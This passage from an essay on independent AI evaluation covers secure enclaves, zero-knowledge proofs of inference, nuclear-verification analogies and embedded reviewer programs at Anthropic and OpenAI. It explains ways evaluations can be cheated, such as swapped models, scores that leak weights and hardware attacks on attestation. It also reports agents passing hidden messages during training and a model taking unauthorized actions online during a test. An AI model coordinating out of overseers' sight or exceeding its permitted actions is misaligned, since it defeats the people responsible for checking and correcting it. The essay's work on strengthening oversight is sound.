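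That evidence covers only the program, so the developer could load a tamer model than the one it sells, and the enclave would correctly run the tests on the wrong model. To close this gap, the enclave could also compute a hash of the loaded weights, and the servers that handle real customers could attest to the same hash. This would work only until the next update, because even slight retraining changes the hash. It also would not cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model unless the parties included those in the hash.

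The agreed code can also leak secrets. A dishonest reviewer could write a test that hides a few bits of the model's weights in the last decimal places of a score. The developer can guard against this by reading the code carefully and limiting its output, but tighter limits make it harder for the reviewer to investigate a surprising result. If the output is only a single pass or fail, it reveals almost nothing about the model, but the reviewer can't tell from it whether a failure came from the model or from a bug in the test.

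### The OpenMined pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analyzing other people's private data, tried this procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AISI. The trial used public material in place of secrets. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor's protections with those of an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI.

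With everyone on a call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, or about 4 percent. People spent the rest reading, checking and approving. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5 percent from the protected chip, so they consider the approval process the main thing to improve. Half an hour is reasonable for a five-row test, but a serious review might need hundreds of different tests, many of them written in response to earlier results, and spending that long on joint approval for each would be a heavy burden.

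The pilot left two larger technical problems open. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The timing of messages between the many chips that run a large model might also reveal something about its design. Trask and colleagues say researchers still need to study and fix this kind of leak.

OpenMined's software, PySyft, got a more realistic trial in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how evaluators used confidential prompts to test a Google model, which OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts.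 The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

For the first time, both sides had put real secrets into the enclave, a considerable advance on using GPT-2 and five public rows. But "frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash-Lite, the small, cheap member of a 2025 model family. The enclave protected the test from the developer, but the evaluators still had only black-box access to the model. Isaac and colleagues present the enclave mainly as a way to stop models from seeing test questions in advance, and note that contracts and no-logging rules already served that purpose. The enclave replaces part of those promises with a technical check. However, it ran on Google's own cloud, so the company under review controlled the building and the machines.

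NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations using PySyft. It plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

### A glass box with a narrow exit

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, proposes using enclaves to let reviewers look inside a model. Confidential computing, the general name for enclave technology, would protect the model while it runs. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" would give reviewers measurements of the model's internal computation without revealing the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information can leave.

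A limit on how much data can be exported slows theft of a model's weights, but it also restricts what a reviewer can take away. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so copying it at one gigabyte a day would take 1,000 days. But suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 activations of two bytes for every token. That is two megabytes per token, so exporting all the activations for 500 tokens, about a page of text, would use up the day's allowance. The reviewer therefore has to do the analysis where the model runs and export only the results, such as a probe's score or the change in behavior after steering. The limit also protects the model less than the 1,000-day figure suggests, because a thief might train a good imitation on far less than a terabyte of outputs.

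The proposal describes the confidential computing as "production-ready" but says the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested. The layer looks harder, because its designers have to choose the measurements in advance, often before reviewers know what they need. If the interface instead runs any code the reviewer writes, the developer again risks leaks. The proposal also includes three ways of dividing trust between the parties and a small pilot facility. The pilot would probably resolve more of these problems than further design work.

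### Proving which model answered

An enclave attests to which program is running on a particular machine. A different technique mathematically ties an individual answer to a particular set of weights, which addresses the problem of swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues simulated.

The developer first publishes a commitment *c* to its weights *W*. This works like a sealed envelope: outsiders can't read *W* from *c*, and the developer can't later open *c* to reveal different weights. When the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, the developer also produces a proof that it knows some weights *W* for which both of these statements hold:

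*c* = Commit(*W*) and *y* = Model(*W*, *x*)

Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about *W*. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. A zkSNARK is a short version that needs no back-and-forth with the checker.

Until recently this was too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such methods as thousands of times slower than simply running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir, 2026) reported hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, and proposed a lighter method that checks samples of the computation.

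In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that uses zkSNARKs. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the prototype can produce proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens a second on one H100. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Checking a proof can take much less computation than making one. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* gives checking times of 157 to 648 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for Attestable, a separate system tested on Google's 31-billion-weight Gemma 4.

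At FlashProve's overhead, an evaluation that costs $10,000 to run would cost roughly $700,000 to $950,000 to prove in full. A reviewer could instead collect all the answers first and then demand proofs for a random 1 percent of them, which would add $7,000 to $9,500. If the developer swapped a share *s* of the answers and the reviewer checked *k* answers at random, the chance of missing every swap would be about (1 − *s*)^*k*. With 100 checks, a developer that swapped 5 percent of the answers would go undetected less than 1 percent of the time, but one that swapped only 1 in 1,000 would go undetected about 90 percent of the time. Random checks would therefore usually catch wholesale substitution but probably miss a developer that altered only the few most damaging answers. A reviewer could improve the odds by also demanding proofs for the answers that matter most.

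*TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprinting method that needs less computation. It compresses a model's activations into a short code that a checker can compare with a fresh run. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker needs the model's weights for the fresh run, so an outside reviewer would have to do it inside an enclave or rely on someone who already has the model.

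Developers have their own reasons to want such tools. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that provable outputs can help a company detect tampering by insiders, and that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype. Anthropic also suggests that these proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. They could do so only in part, because a proof can show that an answer came from the committed weights but not that the company has no other model. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, never had customers who could have asked for a proof.

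### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. If a country promises to dismantle a warhead, the inspector wants to know that the sealed container holds one, but a detailed radiation measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. If the inspector comes from a country without nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the host to help that country learn to build them.

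The usual answer is an information barrier. A detector takes the sensitive measurement inside a closed box, a simple computer compares it with agreed limits, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the box leaks nothing (certification), and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the green light (authentication). These needs conflict because the host will not let the inspector's equipment leave the building after it has been near a warhead, and the inspector has little reason to trust equipment that the host supplied.

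The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Their method checked three attributes: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. They made considerable technical progress, but the initiative ended without either country placing weapons material under the scheme. Checking attributes is also a loose test, because a large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass even if the warhead were somewhere else.

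The UK and Norway began a joint project in 2007 that examined more closely whether each side could trust the equipment. They designed an information barrier together and kept it simple so that both could understand every part. In a 2009 exercise, they reversed their real positions, with Norway as the nuclear-armed host and the UK as the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt replaced plutonium. Joint design helps guard against deliberate tricks in the plans, but each side still has to confirm that the finished box matches those plans. Under a common proposal, the host supplies several identical boxes, and the inspector picks one to use and others to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the box that was used near the warhead.

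### A test with no secret to leak

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. The protocol in their 2014 *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, compares a test item with a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts. A beam of neutrons passes through each item to a grid of detectors behind it. The pattern of counts would ordinarily be an image of the design.

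Before the test, however, the host secretly preloads each detector with *N* − μ counts, where μ is the number of neutrons a real warhead should add at that position and *N* is the same for every detector. After a test of a real warhead, every detector reads about *N*, and the image is blank. The random noise reveals nothing either, because neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts with averages *N* − μ and μ is a Poisson count with average *N*, whatever μ is. With *N* = 10,000 the typical noise is 100 counts, so a missing part that changed one reading by 500 would stand out clearly.

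A dishonest host could try to load the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test item. In each round, a host who prepared one false set has a one in two chance of being caught. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping is about 1 in 1,000. Only a host who cheats or makes a mistake risks revealing anything about the design. The paper also proposes detectors filled with droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to rig.

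The protocol needs a genuine reference warhead, which the inspector might get by choosing at random from missiles in service. Reviewers of AI could use the same method to check whether the model in the enclave is the one in use. They would choose live servers at random, at short notice, and require proof that those servers are running the same weights. This would be stronger evidence than accepting whichever copy the developer brings to the test.

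The comparison with warhead inspection is also weaker because a warhead inspector has one fixed question and can accept a pass-or-fail answer. A reviewer looking for scheming often does not know what to ask until something odd turns up in a transcript. Pass-or-fail instruments suit narrow checks, such as whether a private test score exceeds an agreed limit, but would be very frustrating in an investigation like the one after the Hugging Face incident.

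### When the developer owns the hardware

Unlike warhead inspectors, AI reviewers can turn to a third party, the chip's manufacturer, whose signature both sides may be willing to trust. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave can therefore run on either side's cloud without anyone having to trust the cloud's owner.

That argument is reasonable when the owner attacks only through software, but much weaker when the owner can open the machine. NVIDIA does not claim that the H100 protects against sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used a device that cost under $1,000 to tap the connection between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD protections. They also showed that stolen attestation keys could undermine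 NVIDIA's protections for AI chips.

A developer that did this to its own server could run altered code on an unprotected machine and still show the reviewer a valid-looking attestation. It could then read the private test or replace the answers. Whether confidential computing counts as production-ready therefore depends on whose premises the machine is on. If it were moved to the reviewer's premises, the reviewer could steal the weights.

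A neutral data center, with seals and cameras that both sides can inspect, seems the most natural compromise. The reviewer could also choose the servers at random from a large stock and have independent engineers examine some of the others. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser sought more trustworthy hardware by building an information barrier around a processor design from 1975. They reasoned that nobody back then would have hidden a flaw in it to defeat future warhead inspections. Reviewers of a large AI model can't do the same, because the model needs recent chips. For the most important answers, though, they can use a mathematical proof called a zkSNARK, which can be checked without trusting the machine that produced it.

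### The reviewer's own security

A developer also has to consider what happens to the material it hands over. METR sorts its data into four levels: published results, unpublished work on public models, access to private models or hidden reasoning, and highly sensitive company information such as training methods and release dates. It separates the upper two levels with information barriers. Two incidents tested this arrangement in 2026.

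The theft of METR's key in March began with a researcher who had no access to the upper two levels. The researcher had put AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind an app written largely by AI. The app let everyone in when its login check failed. The attacker asked an agent for its key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR overlooked the activity partly because its evaluations often use very large amounts of computing and partly because the key had no spending limit. The separation between levels worked, since the key gave access only to public models.

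It worked less well in May, when attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to advanced models, began probing METR's systems with the help of AI agents. They also tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. The viewer's database wasn't supposed to contain anything from the upper levels, but someone had accidentally included some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed that part of the system in passing, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the bug or read private data.

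METR has since moved its public applications to a separate environment, hired a security lead and tightened its monitoring. Its experience is a reason to keep the most sensitive material inside a secure environment, where a reviewer can analyze it without storing a copy. But reviewers need to keep some transcripts to support their conclusions, and the May incident shows how easily such records can end up in the wrong database.

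Reviewers also have to contain the models they test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AISI reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. The UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its cyber safeguards. On October 1, the UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work still to do.

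## Reviewers who work inside the company

Enclaves and logged connections suit reviewers who already know what to test, but those still working out what to ask can learn more by sitting near the developer's staff. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded reviewers, though on quite different terms.

### What being there adds

The simplest argument for embedding reviewers is that much of the danger lies outside the model. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend just as much on the procedures, controls and norms around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model is used and how staff respond when it does something worrying. A developer can describe all this in a document, but may only explain how the monitoring is meant to work. A reviewer inside the company might notice that nobody reads the alerts.

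Reviewers on site can also find out which records exist. A remote reviewer has to describe the records they want, and the developer's staff decide what matches. Suppose a company uses its models in ten internal systems and monitors nine of them. A remote reviewer who asks for all the monitoring reports will get nine accurate reports and no hint of a tenth system. An embedded reviewer might come across it while using the company's tools, or hear an employee mention it at lunch. That takes some luck, but it becomes more likely when the reviewer stays for months.

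With access to internal tools, reviewers can run their own searches instead of relying on material picked by the developer's staff, as the Hugging Face investigators did at first. They can also get answers to follow-up questions much faster. An engineer sitting nearby could have told METR in a minute that the word it had misread was an agent's name.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. That is roughly 27 person-weeks, compared with fewer than four for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Testing a model could not have revealed the headcount or compute figures. METR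 used the data to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

Embedded reviewers still depend on the developer, which owns the records and could keep its most sensitive work away from them. But hiding something from reviewers who are around for months requires more employees to keep the secret, and any of them might let it slip. How much this helps depends on whether employees are free to talk.

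### The September promises

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI development, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic would give evaluators this access whether or not other companies did.

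OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on September 12 that employee-like access was "a great idea", according to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls his statement a vow.

About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. A company could satisfy that wording with a much shallower review than the one Amodei had described.

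When OpenAI announced its own program in November, it presented the program as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's statement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this claim plausible but suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger promise. He also credits the company with choosing credible evaluators and acting voluntarily.

### The terms the companies agreed to

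Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It was also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR's eleven-week assessment had begun two months before the announcement, so some of that work may predate the new access.

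Anthropic gives a six-person METR team laptops, office space, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to what its own risk assessment team has. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic does not pay METR, and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AISI fund METR. Сизов (2026) adds in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

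OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that makes tools for examining the internals of models. Apollo describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in public statements, and Transluce does so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

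| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo Research; OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| Duration | Promised as ongoing | Apollo Research: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Models and checkpoints | Access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | Apollo Research: selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints. Transluce: a handful of models, at least one of them internal. METR: checkpoints from one training run |
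| Documents and records | Same standard; METR's first assessment used data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI usage | Apollo Research: training data, test results, records of changes to training, flagged behavior. Transluce: selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents. METR: transcripts and monitoring records from one run |
| Internal messaging | Same standard for internal tools | None, according to a critic quoted by NPR |
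| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with risk colleagues | Apollo Research: pre-approved contacts, and a duty to tell OpenAI about others |
| Questions | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | A set topic for each organization; METR chooses its priorities within one training run |
| Pay | None; free use of models | Transluce: none; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
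| Disputes | METR may say publicly whether it thinks redactions were justified | Transluce: OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee, which it may also approach directly |

The two companies differ most in how they define access. Anthropic defines it by comparison with an existing job, so if its risk team gets a new tool next month, METR has a reasonable claim to the same tool. OpenAI uses lists, and reviewers have to ask for anything that isn't on them. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Anthropic's approach is better for a reviewer who doesn't know that a record exists, because the reviewer can come across it without asking for it.

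Anthropic's "roughly equal" standard leaves some room for argument, and a risk team may not know everything that matters. Outside reviewers with the same access as the OpenAI leaders who didn't know about the agents' message board could have missed it too.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, although it will see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had. It calls the pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a more complete assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

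### What narrow questions can and cannot find

OpenAI's narrower approach has some merit, because a team with one clear question has a good chance of answering it, while a team allowed to look at everything for six weeks might produce very little. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they were the most important for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

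METR's first OpenAI assignment is a fairly strong example. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (the reward-based part of training), and for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample the relevant checkpoints and use transcripts from training and testing, along with the monitors' records. Within the agreed limits, it sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second METR assessment, which would cover the monitors themselves.

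This covers an important part of what went wrong before the Hugging Face incident, since the agents started leaving each other messages during training. But METR can find such a problem only if it occurs in the chosen run, and may never hear about agents misbehaving in a smaller experiment. Size is a sensible basis for choosing where to start, and perhaps the best one available before anyone has looked, but it only roughly predicts where problems will appear.

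Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses after the main phase of training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce can read the models' raw reasoning and use some of its own tools and tests, so it should be able to check whether OpenAI's tests miss behavior that other tests catch. But the agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, so the public report will cover only released ones.

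Apollo Research has more time and a harder assignment. It will examine the four claims about subversion that it had proposed as the basis of a safety argument. The claims cover training, tests, internal use and detection. Its six people would put in about 100 person-weeks over four months if they all worked full time. For the first stage, OpenAI has agreed to provide models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers who can explain them.

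The claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use looks the hardest to check under these terms. Logs can show what the monitors caught. Employees are a natural source for what the monitors missed, because some use the models all day and may have seen something odd that never triggered an alert. They might mention it to a colleague in a chat without filing a report. Apollo Research's rules on employee contact make it harder for reviewers to hear about these incidents.

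Goodfire's researchers will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training, and their findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own staff. This is hardly outside review in the usual sense, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, and the work may well make the models safer, but the work doesn't provide a fourth independent opinion on whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

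### Rules for talking to employees

OpenAI maintains a list of employees whom Apollo Research may talk to. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's reviewers, the reviewers have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says the reviewers can ask to speak with other people.

There are ordinary reasons for such a rule. OpenAI has to protect secrets that many of its employees aren't allowed to know, and it will want a record of who has told outsiders what. The list also gives the people on it explicit permission to talk, so they don't have to guess whether their managers would approve.

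The rule mainly affects employees who have noticed a problem and don't want their managers to know that they reported it. Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each has a 10 percent chance of mentioning it to a reviewer during the assessment. If they decide independently, the reviewer has about a 65 percent chance of hearing about it. If the duty to tell the company cuts each employee's chance to 1 percent, the reviewer's chance drops to about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rule can prevent reviewers from hearing most of what they otherwise would, even if it doesn't completely stop anyone from speaking.

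The list also restricts chance conversations, which are a large part of the reason to be in the building. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". A reviewer with a list can be limited to asking the people OpenAI thought would know the answer, instead of whoever seems to know it.

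Apollo Research also can't simply publish what it hears. It has to do one of two things first:

- establish the finding independently, for example from logs or an experiment
- get a company attestation from OpenAI

If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule makes the report more trustworthy, because employees can be wrong or repeat a rumor they only half believe. Staff might also become much more guarded if reviewers could publish any casual remark. An attestation puts the company on record, so outsiders can hold it to the statement later. Apollo Research can still use an informal remark as a lead. If an engineer mentions that someone restarted a training run after strange behavior, the reviewers can look for the records of the restart and rely on those.

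When the reviewers can't get the records, they have to ask OpenAI to confirm something that may embarrass it, and OpenAI learns from the request what they have heard. If only three people knew, and the reviewers had recently met one of them, OpenAI could easily guess the source. An employee who understands this has a good reason to stay quiet.

A refusal is also hard for readers to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the claim is false, because it's true but confidential, or because nobody had time to check it. It would help if Apollo Research published how many requests it made and how many were refused, since one refusal out of twenty would mean very little, while fifteen would suggest that something was wrong. It would help even more to publish the reason for each refusal, where OpenAI is willing to give one.

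Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on risk, so the team learns things much more as an employee would. But this encouragement doesn't protect a staff member whose manager later decides they said too much.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI employees recently had reason to worry about that. Two days after Brockman signed the White House Accord, the company dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident.

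OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Koch and the two co-authors say the company later repeated the accusation without further evidence. The researchers deny it, and wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outside parties beyond the mandates of their jobs.

Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an OpenAI IT error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he had been working with executives and the board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. He says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

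The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Koch and the co-authors openly criticize OpenAI and help AI whistleblowers speak out, so their account is not neutral. OpenAI might also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. A company that lets in outside reviewers can still have good reason to dismiss an employee who mishandles its secrets.

But other employees can't see the evidence either. If Balesni's account is accurate, an employee can lose their job for talking to safety organizations, even when they believe it is part of the work. Even if his account is mistaken, a cautious employee may believe it. The list of approved contacts should help a little, because it makes clear who has permission to talk. Korbak already had a role dealing with an evaluator, though, so being on the list may not feel like much protection.

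### The open letter's conditions

On September 18, before either company had announced its terms, the AI Evaluator Forum published a letter on what embedding would require. The forum is a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR and AVERI. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), it asked for:

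- the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces as the company's internal assessors have
- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- independence, and protection from coercion and retaliation
- evaluators with different perspectives and specialties at each company

Anthropic comes much closer on access, since its standard is almost the same as the letter's. OpenAI does well on access to the board, because Transluce can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. If OpenAI's managers kept an alarming finding out of the public version, people with some authority over the company would still read it. OpenAI's first group is also more varied, with four organizations working on different questions, while Anthropic's announcement centers on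 METR. Neither company grants full freedom to publish, because both kept redaction rights.

As the newspaper describes it, the letter's condition on retaliation protects evaluators, but the three people OpenAI dismissed were employees. Protecting evaluators is not much use if the company can punish employees for talking to them. A stronger condition would also cover employees who give information to an approved reviewer in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

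The letter's backers also stand to benefit, since METR belongs to the forum and is one of the evaluators that would get the access. That interest doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, but it does make the letter partly a negotiating position, and developers could fairly ask which conditions matter most for finding problems.

### Objections to both programs

Gyges, writing before either program began, argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it had too few staff, it was not independent enough, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

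The strongest objection seems to be that METR lacks authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank can't remove them when they become inconvenient. METR can publish and complain, which may hurt a company that wants the public's trust, but it can't force Anthropic to keep giving it access. The objection about independence has some force too. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they review or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic but did use free tokens from it, mostly for data analysis. Refusing all such offers would leave METR with much less computing for analysis, so it is probably sensible to accept the computing and disclose it.

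OpenAI's critics have focused on access. Von Arx described the scopes as very narrow and noted that none of the reviewers could use Slack, the company's internal messaging system. "Imagine being an 'employee'" with no Slack and only approved coworkers to talk to about company information, Von Arx said. Old messages are valuable because staff wrote them before they knew a reviewer would ask. They can show when somebody first noticed a problem, which staff may remember differently months later.

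Internal messages contain legal advice and private matters, and employees might move their frankest discussions elsewhere if they knew outsiders were reading. As a compromise, the company could let reviewers search selected channels, such as those where staff discuss monitoring alerts, and log every search. Reviewers would miss some of the stray remarks that make messages useful, but this would be much better than no access.

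Even complete access wouldn't guarantee a useful review. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure the results are useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Embedded work is particularly hard to repeat. Another team can't easily check a conclusion based on a conversation and a confidential dashboard, so it helps if reviewers turn their impressions into tests that others with access could run.

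METR ran into a related problem at Anthropic. After months inside the company, METR had the same facts as the people who worked there. But much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about it.

OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns, so that the industry can develop good practices. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected a finished system in November, but OpenAI did have some guidance. The forum's letter had been public for eight weeks, and Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the same forum. Anthropic had also shown a month earlier that a developer could offer broader terms.

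Readers should be able to check whether access deepens, because Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If the same requests fail again in the larger assessment planned for early 2027, it will be much harder to attribute the limits to a lack of standards.

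## What reviewers may publish and how gaps are disclosed

By late October 2026, METR's team at Anthropic knew things about the company's research that almost nobody outside the company knew. How much of this others could learn depended on the publication terms METR had accepted. These terms matter about as much as access does, because a developer gives up very little by showing a reviewer everything if it can then stop the reviewer from repeating any of it.

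### From veto to free publication

A veto gives the developer the most control, because it can stop a review from being published. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could block publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes, none of them to its conclusions.

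So the veto did no visible harm in that case, but readers normally see only the reviews a developer chose not to block. If a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the three least favorable, the reviewers behind the other seven can truthfully say that the developer changed nothing, yet the public record will still make the developer look better than it should. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future work.

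Under the next strongest term, the developer can redact any non-public information. The reviewer can always publish something, but nearly everything an embedded reviewer learns is non-public, so the developer can remove most of the evidence from a report while leaving its conclusions in. OpenAI had this right over the report on the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic had it over METR's November assessment. EconoTimes described Anthropic's authority as covering "certain sensitive findings", which sounds much narrower than the right METR described about two weeks later.

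A contract can instead limit redactions to stated grounds, such as dangerous biological detail or a method for getting past safeguards. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has suggested something similar for evaluators' own reports. According to the UK AISI, it favors maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Withholding them would prevent misuse and keep test material out of future training data. If the contract lists the grounds, a reviewer can object to a cut that fits none of them. This protection is weak if one of the grounds is "commercially sensitive", or if the developer decides every dispute.

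A developer can explain its redactions without accepting any limit on what it may redact. Anthropic gave METR reasons for its redactions, but Bot Mutiny describes Anthropic's right to make them as unilateral.

With free publication, the reviewer alone decides what to publish. People who test a public model through an ordinary account more or less have this freedom. The AI Evaluator Forum asked for it in its September letter, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI agreed. That is understandable, and free publication might not leave the public better informed. A developer that can't remove anything from a report will probably show the reviewer less, and its staff will choose their words more carefully. A reviewer who accepts some redactions may reach a more accurate conclusion, but readers need to know what is missing to decide how much to trust it.

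### Stating what is missing

Reviewers can publish a record of the gaps that lists what they asked for, what the developer refused or redacted, and how this affected their conclusions. They can often do this without revealing the withheld information.

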